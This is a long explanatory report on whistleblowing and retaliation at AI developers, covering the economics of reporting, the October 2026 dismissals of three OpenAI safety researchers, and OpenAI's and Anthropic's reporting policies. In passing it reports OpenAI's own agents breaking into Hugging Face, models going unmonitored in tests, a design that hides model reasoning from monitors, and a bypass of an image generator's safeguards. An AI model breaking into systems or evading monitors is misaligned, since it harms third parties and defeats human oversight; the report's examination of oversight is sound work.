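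Like Becker's formula, the calculation counts only the average loss, so it understates how much she will reasonably fear the risk if the equity is most of what she owns. It also leaves out what she risks by staying silent. She may feel guilty for years, or be blamed herself if the missing test comes to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales thought that a wish to avoid legal liability played a part in 35% of the cases where they knew who the employee was.

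### When an investigation gives the reporter away

The last row of the table includes a helpful response as part of the danger because investigating a complaint can reveal who made it. Suppose a developer investigates every complaint about a skipped test and never checks otherwise. A manager who has cancelled a test can tell the one engineer who knows about it, "If anyone looks into this, I'll know it was you." Even if the company keeps her name secret, he can infer from the investigation that she complained.

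*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models whistleblowing as a game between three players. A principal (the company) wants to stop an agent (the manager) from misbehaving and relies on reports from a monitor (the engineer), who can't prove what she says. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal steps in. This threat is most effective when the principal acts on every complaint and never acts without one, so the monitor keeps quiet and the principal learns nothing.

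They propose that the principal sometimes investigate without a complaint and sometimes leave a complaint alone, so that an investigation is weaker evidence that somebody complained. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the engineer has reported him. The company checks 60% of teams with a complaint and 10% of teams without one. Out of 1,000 managers in his position, 100 would have a complaint against them, and the company would check 60 of those. It would also check 90 of the other 900. So if the company checks his team, the chance that she complained is 60 in 150, or 40%, compared with 100% under the first policy.

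If he punished her anyway, he would usually be punishing an innocent colleague, and he might lose the only person who understands his evaluation software. The threat would also be less persuasive, because even if she kept quiet, she could be punished for a random check she had nothing to do with.

The drawback is that the company ignores 40% of complaints. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the published version of the paper, explains that this can still be worthwhile because a principal (here, the company) that is too responsive to information shuts down communication. A company that acts on six of ten complaints learns more than one that would act on every complaint but receives none.

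Chassang and Padró i Miquel also suggest a sequence: "first get monitors to complain, then scale up enforcement". In the example, the company might begin by checking 12% of teams with a complaint and 2% of those without. The chance that a checked team had a complaint is still 40%, because both rates have fallen by the same factor, but each complaint does less to raise a team's chance of being checked, so staff may be more willing to speak. Once complaints start to arrive, the company can raise the rates to 60% and 10%.

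This conflicts somewhat with the case for a credible response, because an engineer whose complaint is among the 40% ignored sees only that nothing happened and may not bother to report again. A developer can reduce the problem by running more random checks instead of ignoring more complaints. If it looked into every complaint and also checked 30% of the other teams, only 27% of the teams it investigated would have had a complaint. Checking that many teams would take a lot of work for most kinds of misconduct, but checking whether a test ran takes little if the logs are in order.

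Random checks do less to hide a whistleblower's identity when the concern is about a design. If a board suddenly asks whether a new model's reasoning will stay readable, it has almost certainly heard from someone, and perhaps only a few people could have raised the issue.

### Paying people to report

Governments can also change the engineer's decision by paying her. Under the False Claims Act, Americans who reveal a fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In three of the cases Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, the payments were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

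Payments on that scale appear to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and rewards are therefore often available, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and how hierarchical each industry's companies were. But the percentages imply that there were fewer than 20 healthcare cases, and healthcare may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as employees' contact with the patients affected by false billing.

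The evidence gives little support to the common objection that rewards attract weak or dishonest claims. The worry is that an employee with a poor case loses little by filing, and that one about to be dismissed may want the legal protection whistleblowers get. The proportion of frivolous shareholder suits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that after appeals-court decisions made rewards under the False Claims Act more generous, employees filed more lawsuits and the government joined a higher percentage of them. That percentage would probably have fallen if most of the extra cases had been weak. Regulators did spend longer investigating, though, which takes resources even when the claims are good.

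These results come from a system in which a claimant normally needs a lawyer and gets nothing unless the government recovers money. A programme that paid for every tip might attract very different people.

The other objection is that rewards for external reports draw people away from internal ones. Companies have self-interested reasons to oppose these rewards, but the objection has some merit, because a manager can rerun a three-week test well before a regulator finishes reviewing a complaint. A share of the fine may also give an employee a reason to wait until the breach gets worse. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of hotline reports after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced rewards for external reports.

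That is weak evidence of crowding out. If 7 of 1,000 reports concern accounting and staff then file 200 more about harassment, the accounting share falls from 0.7% to under 0.6% even if nobody takes an accounting complaint elsewhere. The researchers also found no sign that companies with busier hotlines had more or fewer external reports, although this doesn't test the effect of rewards directly. A legislature worried about crowding out could pay the same reward to people who report internally first.

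For AI developers the bigger difficulty is that there may be no recovered money for a whistleblower to share. The government can recover what it paid on a false claim for medical treatment, but a skipped safety test may bring only a modest fine or none. If the fine were $1 million and the engineer received 20% of it for a successful report, her $200,000 reward would lower her threshold from $1 million to $800,000. To lower it to zero, the fine would have to be $5 million, and she would have to be confident of getting her share. An employer can retaliate the same week, while some claimants in the fraud cases waited five to ten years for their share.

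## What has happened to people who raised concerns in technology and AI firms?

Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, partly because few complaints about AI safety end in court. The evidence comes from a handful of lawsuits and agency decisions, press reports, open letters, and interviews such as those Gladstone AI held with staff at leading labs. A survey of staff at frontier AI developers by Coventry University and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, is meant to fill some of the gap.

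Published cases can show how a dispute unfolded, but not how common such disputes are. Nobody counts the reports that companies handle well. If an engineer points out that a safety test is missing and her team runs it a few days later, she has no reason to call a journalist. Suppose one developer handles 95 of every 100 concerns properly and punishes the people who raised the other five, while a second developer punishes people for raising 50. Reporters with limited time might write about three cases at each, and the two companies would look the same.

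### Five disputes at technology companies

Staff at large technology companies accused their employers of retaliation long before the recent disputes at AI developers, and courts have rarely decided such cases.

| Who | Concern | What they tried inside | The company's answer | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, Google, 2018–19 | Google's handling of sexual harassment | Helped organise a walkout of about 20,000 staff | Denied punishing them for it | No ruling |
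| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | An order to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name | Asked managers to explain and set conditions for staying | Said she had resigned; she says Google fired her | No ruling |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | Harm to teenagers and the spread of dangerous content | Raised problems at work, then copied internal research | Said her claims gave a false picture | She had already resigned, so there was no dismissal to rule on |
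| Peiter Zatko, Twitter, 2022 | Weak security, and what executives told the board about it | Warned executives | Said it dismissed him for poor performance | Settled for about $7 million |
| Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp (owned by Meta), 2025 | Engineers' wide access to users' data | Warned managers and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg | Said it dismissed him for poor performance | Meta says a federal agency rejected his retaliation complaint; he then sued |

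Zatko and Baig both worked in security, and outsiders can't easily check how well they did their jobs. A head of security reports problems all the time, so he will almost always have made a complaint shortly before losing his job, whatever the reason he lost it. Performance reviews are better evidence of retaliation than timing is. Baig alleges that managers began criticising his work within days of his first report. If his earlier reviews were good, that would count against Meta.

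Gebru and Google disagree about whether she was dismissed. She had told managers that she would arrange a leaving date if they didn't meet her conditions, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. About two months later, the company dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the AI ethics team with her. Mitchell had been searching her own work messages for evidence of how Google treated Gebru, and Google said she had moved confidential files outside the company. Both statements can be true, because employees often have to break their employer's information rules to collect evidence against it.

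Some of these concerns changed what the companies did. Google stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration about a week after the walkout, although both organisers had left by the following summer. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within weeks of the first articles based on Haugen's documents. A company may therefore accept that a complaint was right and still treat the person who made it badly.

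### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI has the longest public record of such disputes among frontier developers. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned). OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could sell those shares for cash, so someone might keep $2 million in equity but be unable to spend any of it.

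Altman said he hadn't known about the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that documents with his signature then surfaced. It describes an affidavit by Todor Markov, a former researcher, who concluded that Altman had lied to staff. A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the terms, but signing something so important to his employees without reading it would also be concerning.

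Within days of the first reports, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises. That August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman what the company had changed to let staff take concerns to federal regulators without penalty (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Five other senators had demanded information a few days earlier. By then, employees had also warned that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of its latest model.

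OpenAI's agreements are unusually good evidence because outsiders could read them and didn't have to guess at anyone's motive. They also show how fear can keep people quiet without any retaliation. Even if Altman was right that the company never took back a share, the threat of doing so gave hundreds of people a reason not to speak. It is unclear how many would otherwise have spoken up.

### Two earlier dismissals

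A month before the exit agreements became public, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team. He says he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and sent it to board members after a security incident. OpenAI said it dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner replied that the document contained nothing sensitive, that colleagues often shared drafts this way, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure. Mowshowitz finds Aschenbrenner's account credible and notes that, unlike people in some later cases, he at least learned exactly which action the company objected to.

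In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she thought the company's protections against child exploitation material weren't good enough. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public has not seen the complaint against her or the evidence for it, and has little besides the timing to judge whether her objections led to her dismissal.

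### Three researchers and their phones

The October 2026 dismissals are better documented, though the record is far from complete. They began with a leak to the news site The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees, including Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

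The investigators suspected that the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that some of the three had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 pm and dismissed them. The news broke on 1 October.

The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

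- Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation.
- Balesni says he learned on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property.
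- Wang says OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Some of their contact with him was part of their work. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records of the break-in, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack as well as on Signal. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies should avoid models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni says he wrote a similar proposal, got permission to discuss it with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sending it. He had also talked to a board member and a senior executive about it.

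According to Financial Express, Wang wrote that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's mailbox for recruiting, and that the IT department didn't remove the access when she later asked it to. She says her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive at once.

On 8 October, the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and continue to let safety staff talk to people outside the company. They also said they had acted within the company's norms, which were changing as staff dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their worry that employees "are now unclear on where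 they stand".

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that they agreed with much of the letter but stood by the dismissals. In their note, which The Indian Express printed in full, they said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but they did not describe the breach. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox in itself.

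### What has emerged since

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information. By late November, no public reply to the letter and no lawsuit by the three researchers seems to have surfaced.

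In the letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. Casar had written to OpenAI about the break-in over the summer, and the company's August reply did not mention those warnings.

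If the account is right, these two employees reported a real danger through the proper channel, to people with the power to act, and were overruled to keep the launch on schedule. Nobody has claimed that OpenAI punished them, so even a perfect ban on retaliation would not have helped them.

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR in November. However, Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of the new agreements unacceptable.

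California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal more. The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out his company for a problem every major lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The allegations concern safeguards, not the dismissals, and no court has tested them. But a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal emails, which might show who warned whom about monitoring and what happened next.

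### How to read a disputed dismissal

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. OpenAI's denial is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't retaliate. The researchers' belief that OpenAI was punishing them is also very weak evidence, because someone who had broken a rule without thinking it serious would probably believe that too.

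People usually look first at the timing of a dismissal, but timing is more useful evidence when complaints are rare. If someone with ten years of good reviews reports her manager on a Tuesday and loses her job that Friday, coincidence is a poor explanation. The three people OpenAI dismissed had been criticising its plans for months, which makes the dismissals look suspicious. But OpenAI says its staff argue about safety every day, and if that is true, almost any safety researcher it dismisses will have raised a concern recently.

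Written reasons make it harder for a company to change its explanation later. The researchers say they received none. OpenAI gave the three researchers different reasons, but they could have broken different rules. Conflicting reasons given to one person would be more suspicious, and Wang's case comes closest to that. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing the mailbox, while the company says the access itself wasn't the problem. It may have objected to something she did with an email, but it hasn't said so.

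The best evidence of why a company dismissed someone is usually how it treated other people who did the same thing. Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If dozens of OpenAI employees used them to talk to outsiders about work and kept their jobs, the Signal messages are a weak explanation for dismissing him.

Whether a set of dismissals looks like retaliation depends heavily on which employees count as having done the same thing. Suppose 200 employees use unapproved apps to talk to outsiders about work, and 20 of them are outspoken critics of the company's safety practices. The company dismisses three people, all of them critics. If it had picked three of the 200 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is less than one in 1,000. But suppose the company was investigating one leak, and only five employees, four of them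 critics, had been in touch with the suspected go-between. The chance that three people picked at random from those five would all be critics is 40%.

OpenAI's investigation may have been closer to the second case. Greenblatt wanted companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so the employees who agreed with him had the most reason to talk to him. OpenAI might therefore have picked the same three people whether it was only looking for a leak or trying to get rid of critics. It questioned other employees too, and it would help to know whether any of them had also used Signal with Greenblatt and what happened to them. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They might learn more by asking how many people had broken the same rules and kept their jobs.

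Both sides can also be partly right. Aschenbrenner doesn't deny sharing a document, but he says that without the memo he would have got a warning. A company that overlooks small breaches by most employees can punish the ones it dislikes for the same breaches, and every reason it gives will be true. An outsider can detect this only by knowing how the company would have treated a loyal employee, which requires access to its disciplinary files.

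Outsiders almost never get that access. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects dismissed employees as well as the company. Describing a leak in detail might also reveal the leaked information. Other disputes end in a settlement, as Zatko's did, before anyone tests the evidence. An independent lawyer could read the files and publish only a conclusion, but the company would normally choose the lawyer, and staff who distrust the company might not believe the result. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

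### Other AI developers

Fewer disputes have become public at other frontier developers than at OpenAI. Those companies may treat staff better, or their staff may talk to the press less. Reporters also write about OpenAI the most, and its employees post their disagreements on social media unusually freely.

In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them. It had not tied the clauses to vested equity, so they were a milder threat than OpenAI's, but a clause that forbids criticism can silence someone even if no money depends on it.

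Anthropic's best-known dissenter, the researcher Jacob Coxon, left by choice. He resigned publicly in September 2026, having just read METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. He was giving his view of a danger across the industry, not exposing a particular practice that Anthropic had hidden. Nothing suggests that Anthropic drove him out, so the evidence doesn't support treating his resignation as retaliation.

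Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Staff told Time magazine that they had received no meaningful response, but there were no reports that Google punished them for signing. The number of signatures may have protected them, because a company can't dismiss 200 specialists as easily as one.

The clearest case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is that of Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer who resigned. He said in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post had little to do with safety. It ranked AI models by coding ability and placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. xAI treated the post as confidential information, although Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public.

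A case at Microsoft ended somewhat better. In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer there, found that users could get around the safeguards on an OpenAI image generator built into Microsoft products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did. According to CNBC, he got no reply and posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft's lawyers had him take down. He then wrote to senators, and in March 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. Within days Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he complained about, and he still worked there. But Microsoft acted only after he had spent three months raising the problem and he and the press had embarrassed the company.

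### Concerns that changed a decision

In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in 2025.

It is harder to tell whether staff changed OpenAI's approach to security. Employees had warned its leaders about weak controls since before ChatGPT, and in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security, according to NDTV. The warnings may have contributed, but the company had learned a few weeks earlier that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is enough to explain the decision.

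Nearly all the known successes came after staff had gone public or organised in large numbers. Quiet reports may succeed more often than this suggests, since the press seldom hears about the ones that work. The public record can also make protest look more effective than it is, because companies are sometimes right when they claim that they were about to change course anyway.

### Are staff now afraid to speak?

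The dismissed researchers say that OpenAI's remaining staff are frightened. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues "are afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid of raising safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but he is the sort of person a frightened colleague would confide in. Mowshowitz notes that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals. That silence could be a sign of fear, but it could equally mean that the company's lawyers had advised against commenting or that most staff didn't know what had happened.

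There is better evidence of how freely staff spoke beforehand. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak posted "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and added that he was glad to be allowed to say so. Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, a demand their employers might not welcome. She guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers.

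These posts support OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, at least for a time. They might also make the dismissals more frightening than usual, because staff who had watched Korbak criticise the company openly could conclude that they were safe doing the same before they saw security walk him out of the building.

To prove a chilling effect, someone would have to show that staff who weren't punished now say less than they otherwise would. Suppose OpenAI's staff raised 60 concerns in the three months before the dismissals and 40 in the three months after, while staff at a similar company went from 60 to 54. The extra fall of 14 might be due to fear. But OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models around that time, so staff may have had less to complain about. The study of unemployment insurance avoided this kind of problem because states raised benefits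 at different times and for reasons that had little to do with any one employer.

An anonymous survey would be more practical. It would work best if, before October, the same people had answered the same questions, such as whether they would tell an outside evaluator about a skipped test. Without those earlier answers, a survey could show that staff are afraid but not that the dismissals frightened them. They might have been just as afraid in 2024, when all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the letter asking for a right to warn did so anonymously.

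The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI's account is true. When a company says that three people committed a serious breach but won't say what it was, a colleague who talks to METR every week can't tell whether she has been doing the same thing, so her safest course is to stop. If OpenAI named the rule, staff who had never come close to breaking it could relax. The three researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and it could do that without reopening their cases.

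## What do AI developers promise staff who report?

OpenAI already had written rules on raising concerns when it dismissed the three researchers. Its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is publicly available online. Anthropic has published a narrower policy, and most other developers have published only parts of theirs.

Companies write these policies partly to reassure witnesses who fear retaliation or expect nobody to act on a report. An engineer who has seen a colleague skip a safety test will want to know who will read her report and whether that person has a reason to suppress it.

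### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law protects them. It is therefore unclear whether a researcher in San Francisco who reports after resigning can rely on the policy.

OpenAI's staff can report misconduct to their manager, HR, the legal team, security investigators or the compliance team, which runs an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it can't see any metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, although a manager in a small team may still guess who sent the report. Investigators can send the reporter questions through the hotline, and she can answer without giving her name, which removes much of the usual disadvantage of reporting anonymously.

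OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to update the reporter within 30 days. It promises to protect anyone who reports in good faith, meaning with a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. For example, an engineer who reports a missing test that another team had in fact run under a different name is protected if she had good reason to think it was missing, but not if she knew about the other team's test.

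Staff may also go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The examples are all public bodies, including Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General's office, whose hotline takes reports of SB 53 breaches and potentially catastrophic safety issues. The list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. The EU appendix is more generous, acknowledging that the law there may protect someone who goes to the press about an imminent danger, or after the authorities have failed to act.

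OpenAI threatens to discipline or dismiss anyone who retaliates. It also protects people who help someone who reports, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct. But it offers no leniency to an engineer who went along with skipping the test.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion of this kind is necessary, because otherwise an employee could block a bad review by filing a complaint. But companies accused of retaliation often say the person was bad at their job, as Twitter and Meta did, and at OpenAI a company employee decides whether the feedback was honest.

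For certain kinds of complaint, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. A manager could still retaliate after that, at the next annual review. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine AI companies and awards points for monitoring that lasts at least 12 months. None of the nine scored any points for this.

### Misconduct or a safety concern?

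OpenAI sorts reports into "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns", and what happens next depends heavily on the label.

OpenAI investigates credible reports of misconduct. It checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest. They then gather documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. Finally, they discuss their findings with HR and others, and report to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. In serious cases, the company may also notify its audit committee.

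OpenAI responds to a safety concern with a review that it says is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". The compliance team consults technical experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the team can close the matter; if not, it can take the concern to senior leaders, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The 2-day and 30-day targets appear only in the section on misconduct.

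OpenAI expects staff to raise disagreements over judgment calls in ordinary discussions first, and to accept that a decision they dislike may still have been reasonable. If a researcher thinks a model needs another month of testing and the head of her team disagrees, for example, nobody has done anything wrong. People would argue less openly if every such disagreement led to an investigation.

The split between misconduct and safety concerns works less well when someone breaks a safety rule. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. A skipped test could be either, depending on whether someone skipped it on purpose. A witness who sees only an empty test log can't tell whether a manager cancelled the test or somebody forgot to run it. An investigation would show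 which, but the company may not open one unless it already suspects the breach was deliberate.

Whether a report is labelled as misconduct or as a safety concern can also change the outcome. Suppose a manager cancels a required test after consulting the right colleagues and telling them everything. A misconduct investigator should conclude that he broke the framework, but a safety reviewer could conclude that the right people made the decision with enough information, and close the case.

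OpenAI counts some things a worried employee might do as misconduct, including using unapproved communication channels, disclosing confidential information to third parties without permission, and taking documents outside its IT systems unless the law protects doing so. A researcher who messages an outside expert on Signal about a dangerous design could therefore face a formal investigation, while her concern gets only a review.

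Most companies forbid leaks, and a frontier developer has better reasons to do so than most. But OpenAI staff have seen the company cite an unapproved app in its case against three colleagues, so they will probably read the list of what is forbidden more carefully than the paragraphs about speaking up. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 and Anthropic 10 out of 10 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators.

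### Anthropic's narrower policy

In the latest version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, Anthropic commits to letting staff report possible breaches of the framework, anonymously or by name. The details are in a separate reporting policy. According to Anthropic's update log (2026), the company posted a revised version of that policy in March, with more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help an engineer who isn't sure and doesn't want to accuse anyone.

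The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that the published policy isn't a complete whistleblowing policy. It covers suspected breaches of the framework, while unpublished policies cover fraud, harassment and most other misconduct. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, the hotline company whose records Stubben and Welch studied.

Anthropic's staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, keep a record and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board hears about every report in a quarterly update, including unfounded ones. It hears sooner about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, and Anthropic may then tell the public, though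 it doesn't promise to.

The officer has a conflict of interest because the same person approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets unclear parts of the framework, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. An officer who approved a release that skipped a test has a reason to decide that the framework didn't require the test.

Anthropic addresses part of this problem by including a board member among the recipients when a report concerns the officer's own conduct. But if the testing team skipped a test and the officer approved the release without noticing, a complaint about the team can still go to the officer, who will look careless if it is correct. The engineer would do better to send it to the other executive, or to say that she is also complaining about the approval.

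Other parts of the framework make it harder to hide a breach. Anthropic shares the final, unredacted version of each risk report with at least 200 employees. If a report describes a test as complete when it never ran, one of those employees may know. That would make something like the false statement to California easier to catch. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures.

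Any non-disparagement clause the company uses must let people raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. OpenAI's old exit agreements did not allow departing staff to do either.

### Two concerns, followed through

The table shows how both companies' procedures apply to two of the earlier cases, the skipped biological-weapons test and the new design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

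| Concern | Who decides | Possible conflict of interest | What the reporter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test at OpenAI | Investigators and a manager if it looks deliberate; otherwise the compliance team and technical experts | The manager or the experts may want the model released on time | For misconduct, an update within 30 days and as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow; for a safety concern, no set date |
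| Skipped test at Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | The officer may have approved the release | Unclear; the Future of Life Institute gave no points for reply deadlines |
| New design at OpenAI | The compliance team and technical experts, and possibly senior leaders or a board committee | The experts or leaders may have chosen the design | That the review has finished |
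| New design at Anthropic | Unclear from the published rules | Research leaders may favour the design | Unclear |

California law entitles staff to monthly updates when they report certain serious dangers through a developer's anonymous channel.

At OpenAI, the engineer who reports the skipped test is more likely to get a formal investigation if she mentions any evidence that someone skipped it deliberately. She can also point out that, in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to investigating reports of violations. If OpenAI treats her report as a safety concern anyway, it may go to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leaders can override that group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove.

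At Anthropic, an employee who complains about a test first has to show that the framework required it. Recent versions leave more room for argument. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out how Anthropic complies with SB 53 and similar laws. If only the second document required the test, her complaint may fall under one of the unpublished policies.

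Anthropic has some record of admitting breaches. In 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and published a list of shortcomings, which is still in its update log. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that all the shortcomings posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

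Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list. But it broke the rule, judged for itself how much the breach mattered, and then relaxed the rule. That is hard to object to when the breach is a three-day delay. It would be more worrying if the company had released a model without testing it, which is why the yearly outside review matters.

The new design is harder for both companies to handle because nobody has broken a rule. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff plant 100 examples of misbehaviour in each version of a model, and the monitors catch 90 in the old design but only 60 in the new one. If the executives who approved the design never saw those figures, a review could show them, and they might change their minds. If they had seen the figures and preferred the more capable model, the reviewers could reasonably say that the right people had already decided.

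So the review is most useful to someone whose warning hasn't reached senior leaders. It would have offered less to Balesni, who had already taken his objections to a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI acknowledges that some reporters won't be fully satisfied. It could easily help by telling each reporter who had seen her evidence and why they decided as they did. She might still disagree, but she would know that her report had been considered.

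An Anthropic researcher with the same worry can post it in a forum for safety suggestions. This is one of three reporting channels that Anthropic (2026) describes on its transparency page, along with an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and the anonymous channel for breaches of the framework. Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covers credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. It hasn't publicly explained who decides such cases or how.

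She may be able to report her worry as a breach. The framework requires Anthropic's risk reports to describe how the company monitors its models and how much risk remains. If the company leaves the loss of monitoring out of a report, she can complain about the omission. But if it discloses that the monitors now catch only 60 cases in 100, she has no breach to report, however reckless she thinks the design is.

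### Other developers, mostly in their own words

For its index, the Future of Life Institute gave whistleblowing policies up to 10 points for each of 29 features, such as anonymous channels and deadlines. It used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and gave no points where it had no information. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

| Company | What outsiders can read | What the company reported about itself | Average score |
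|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its policy on breaches of its safety framework | A broader internal policy exists | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Details from an earlier survey; it skipped this year's questions on whistleblowing | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Its full policy | Answers about how the policy works | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | A whistleblower policy for staff, with an AI protocol in development | 4.7 |
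| xAI | No whistleblowing policy | Answers from winter 2025 | 1.0 |

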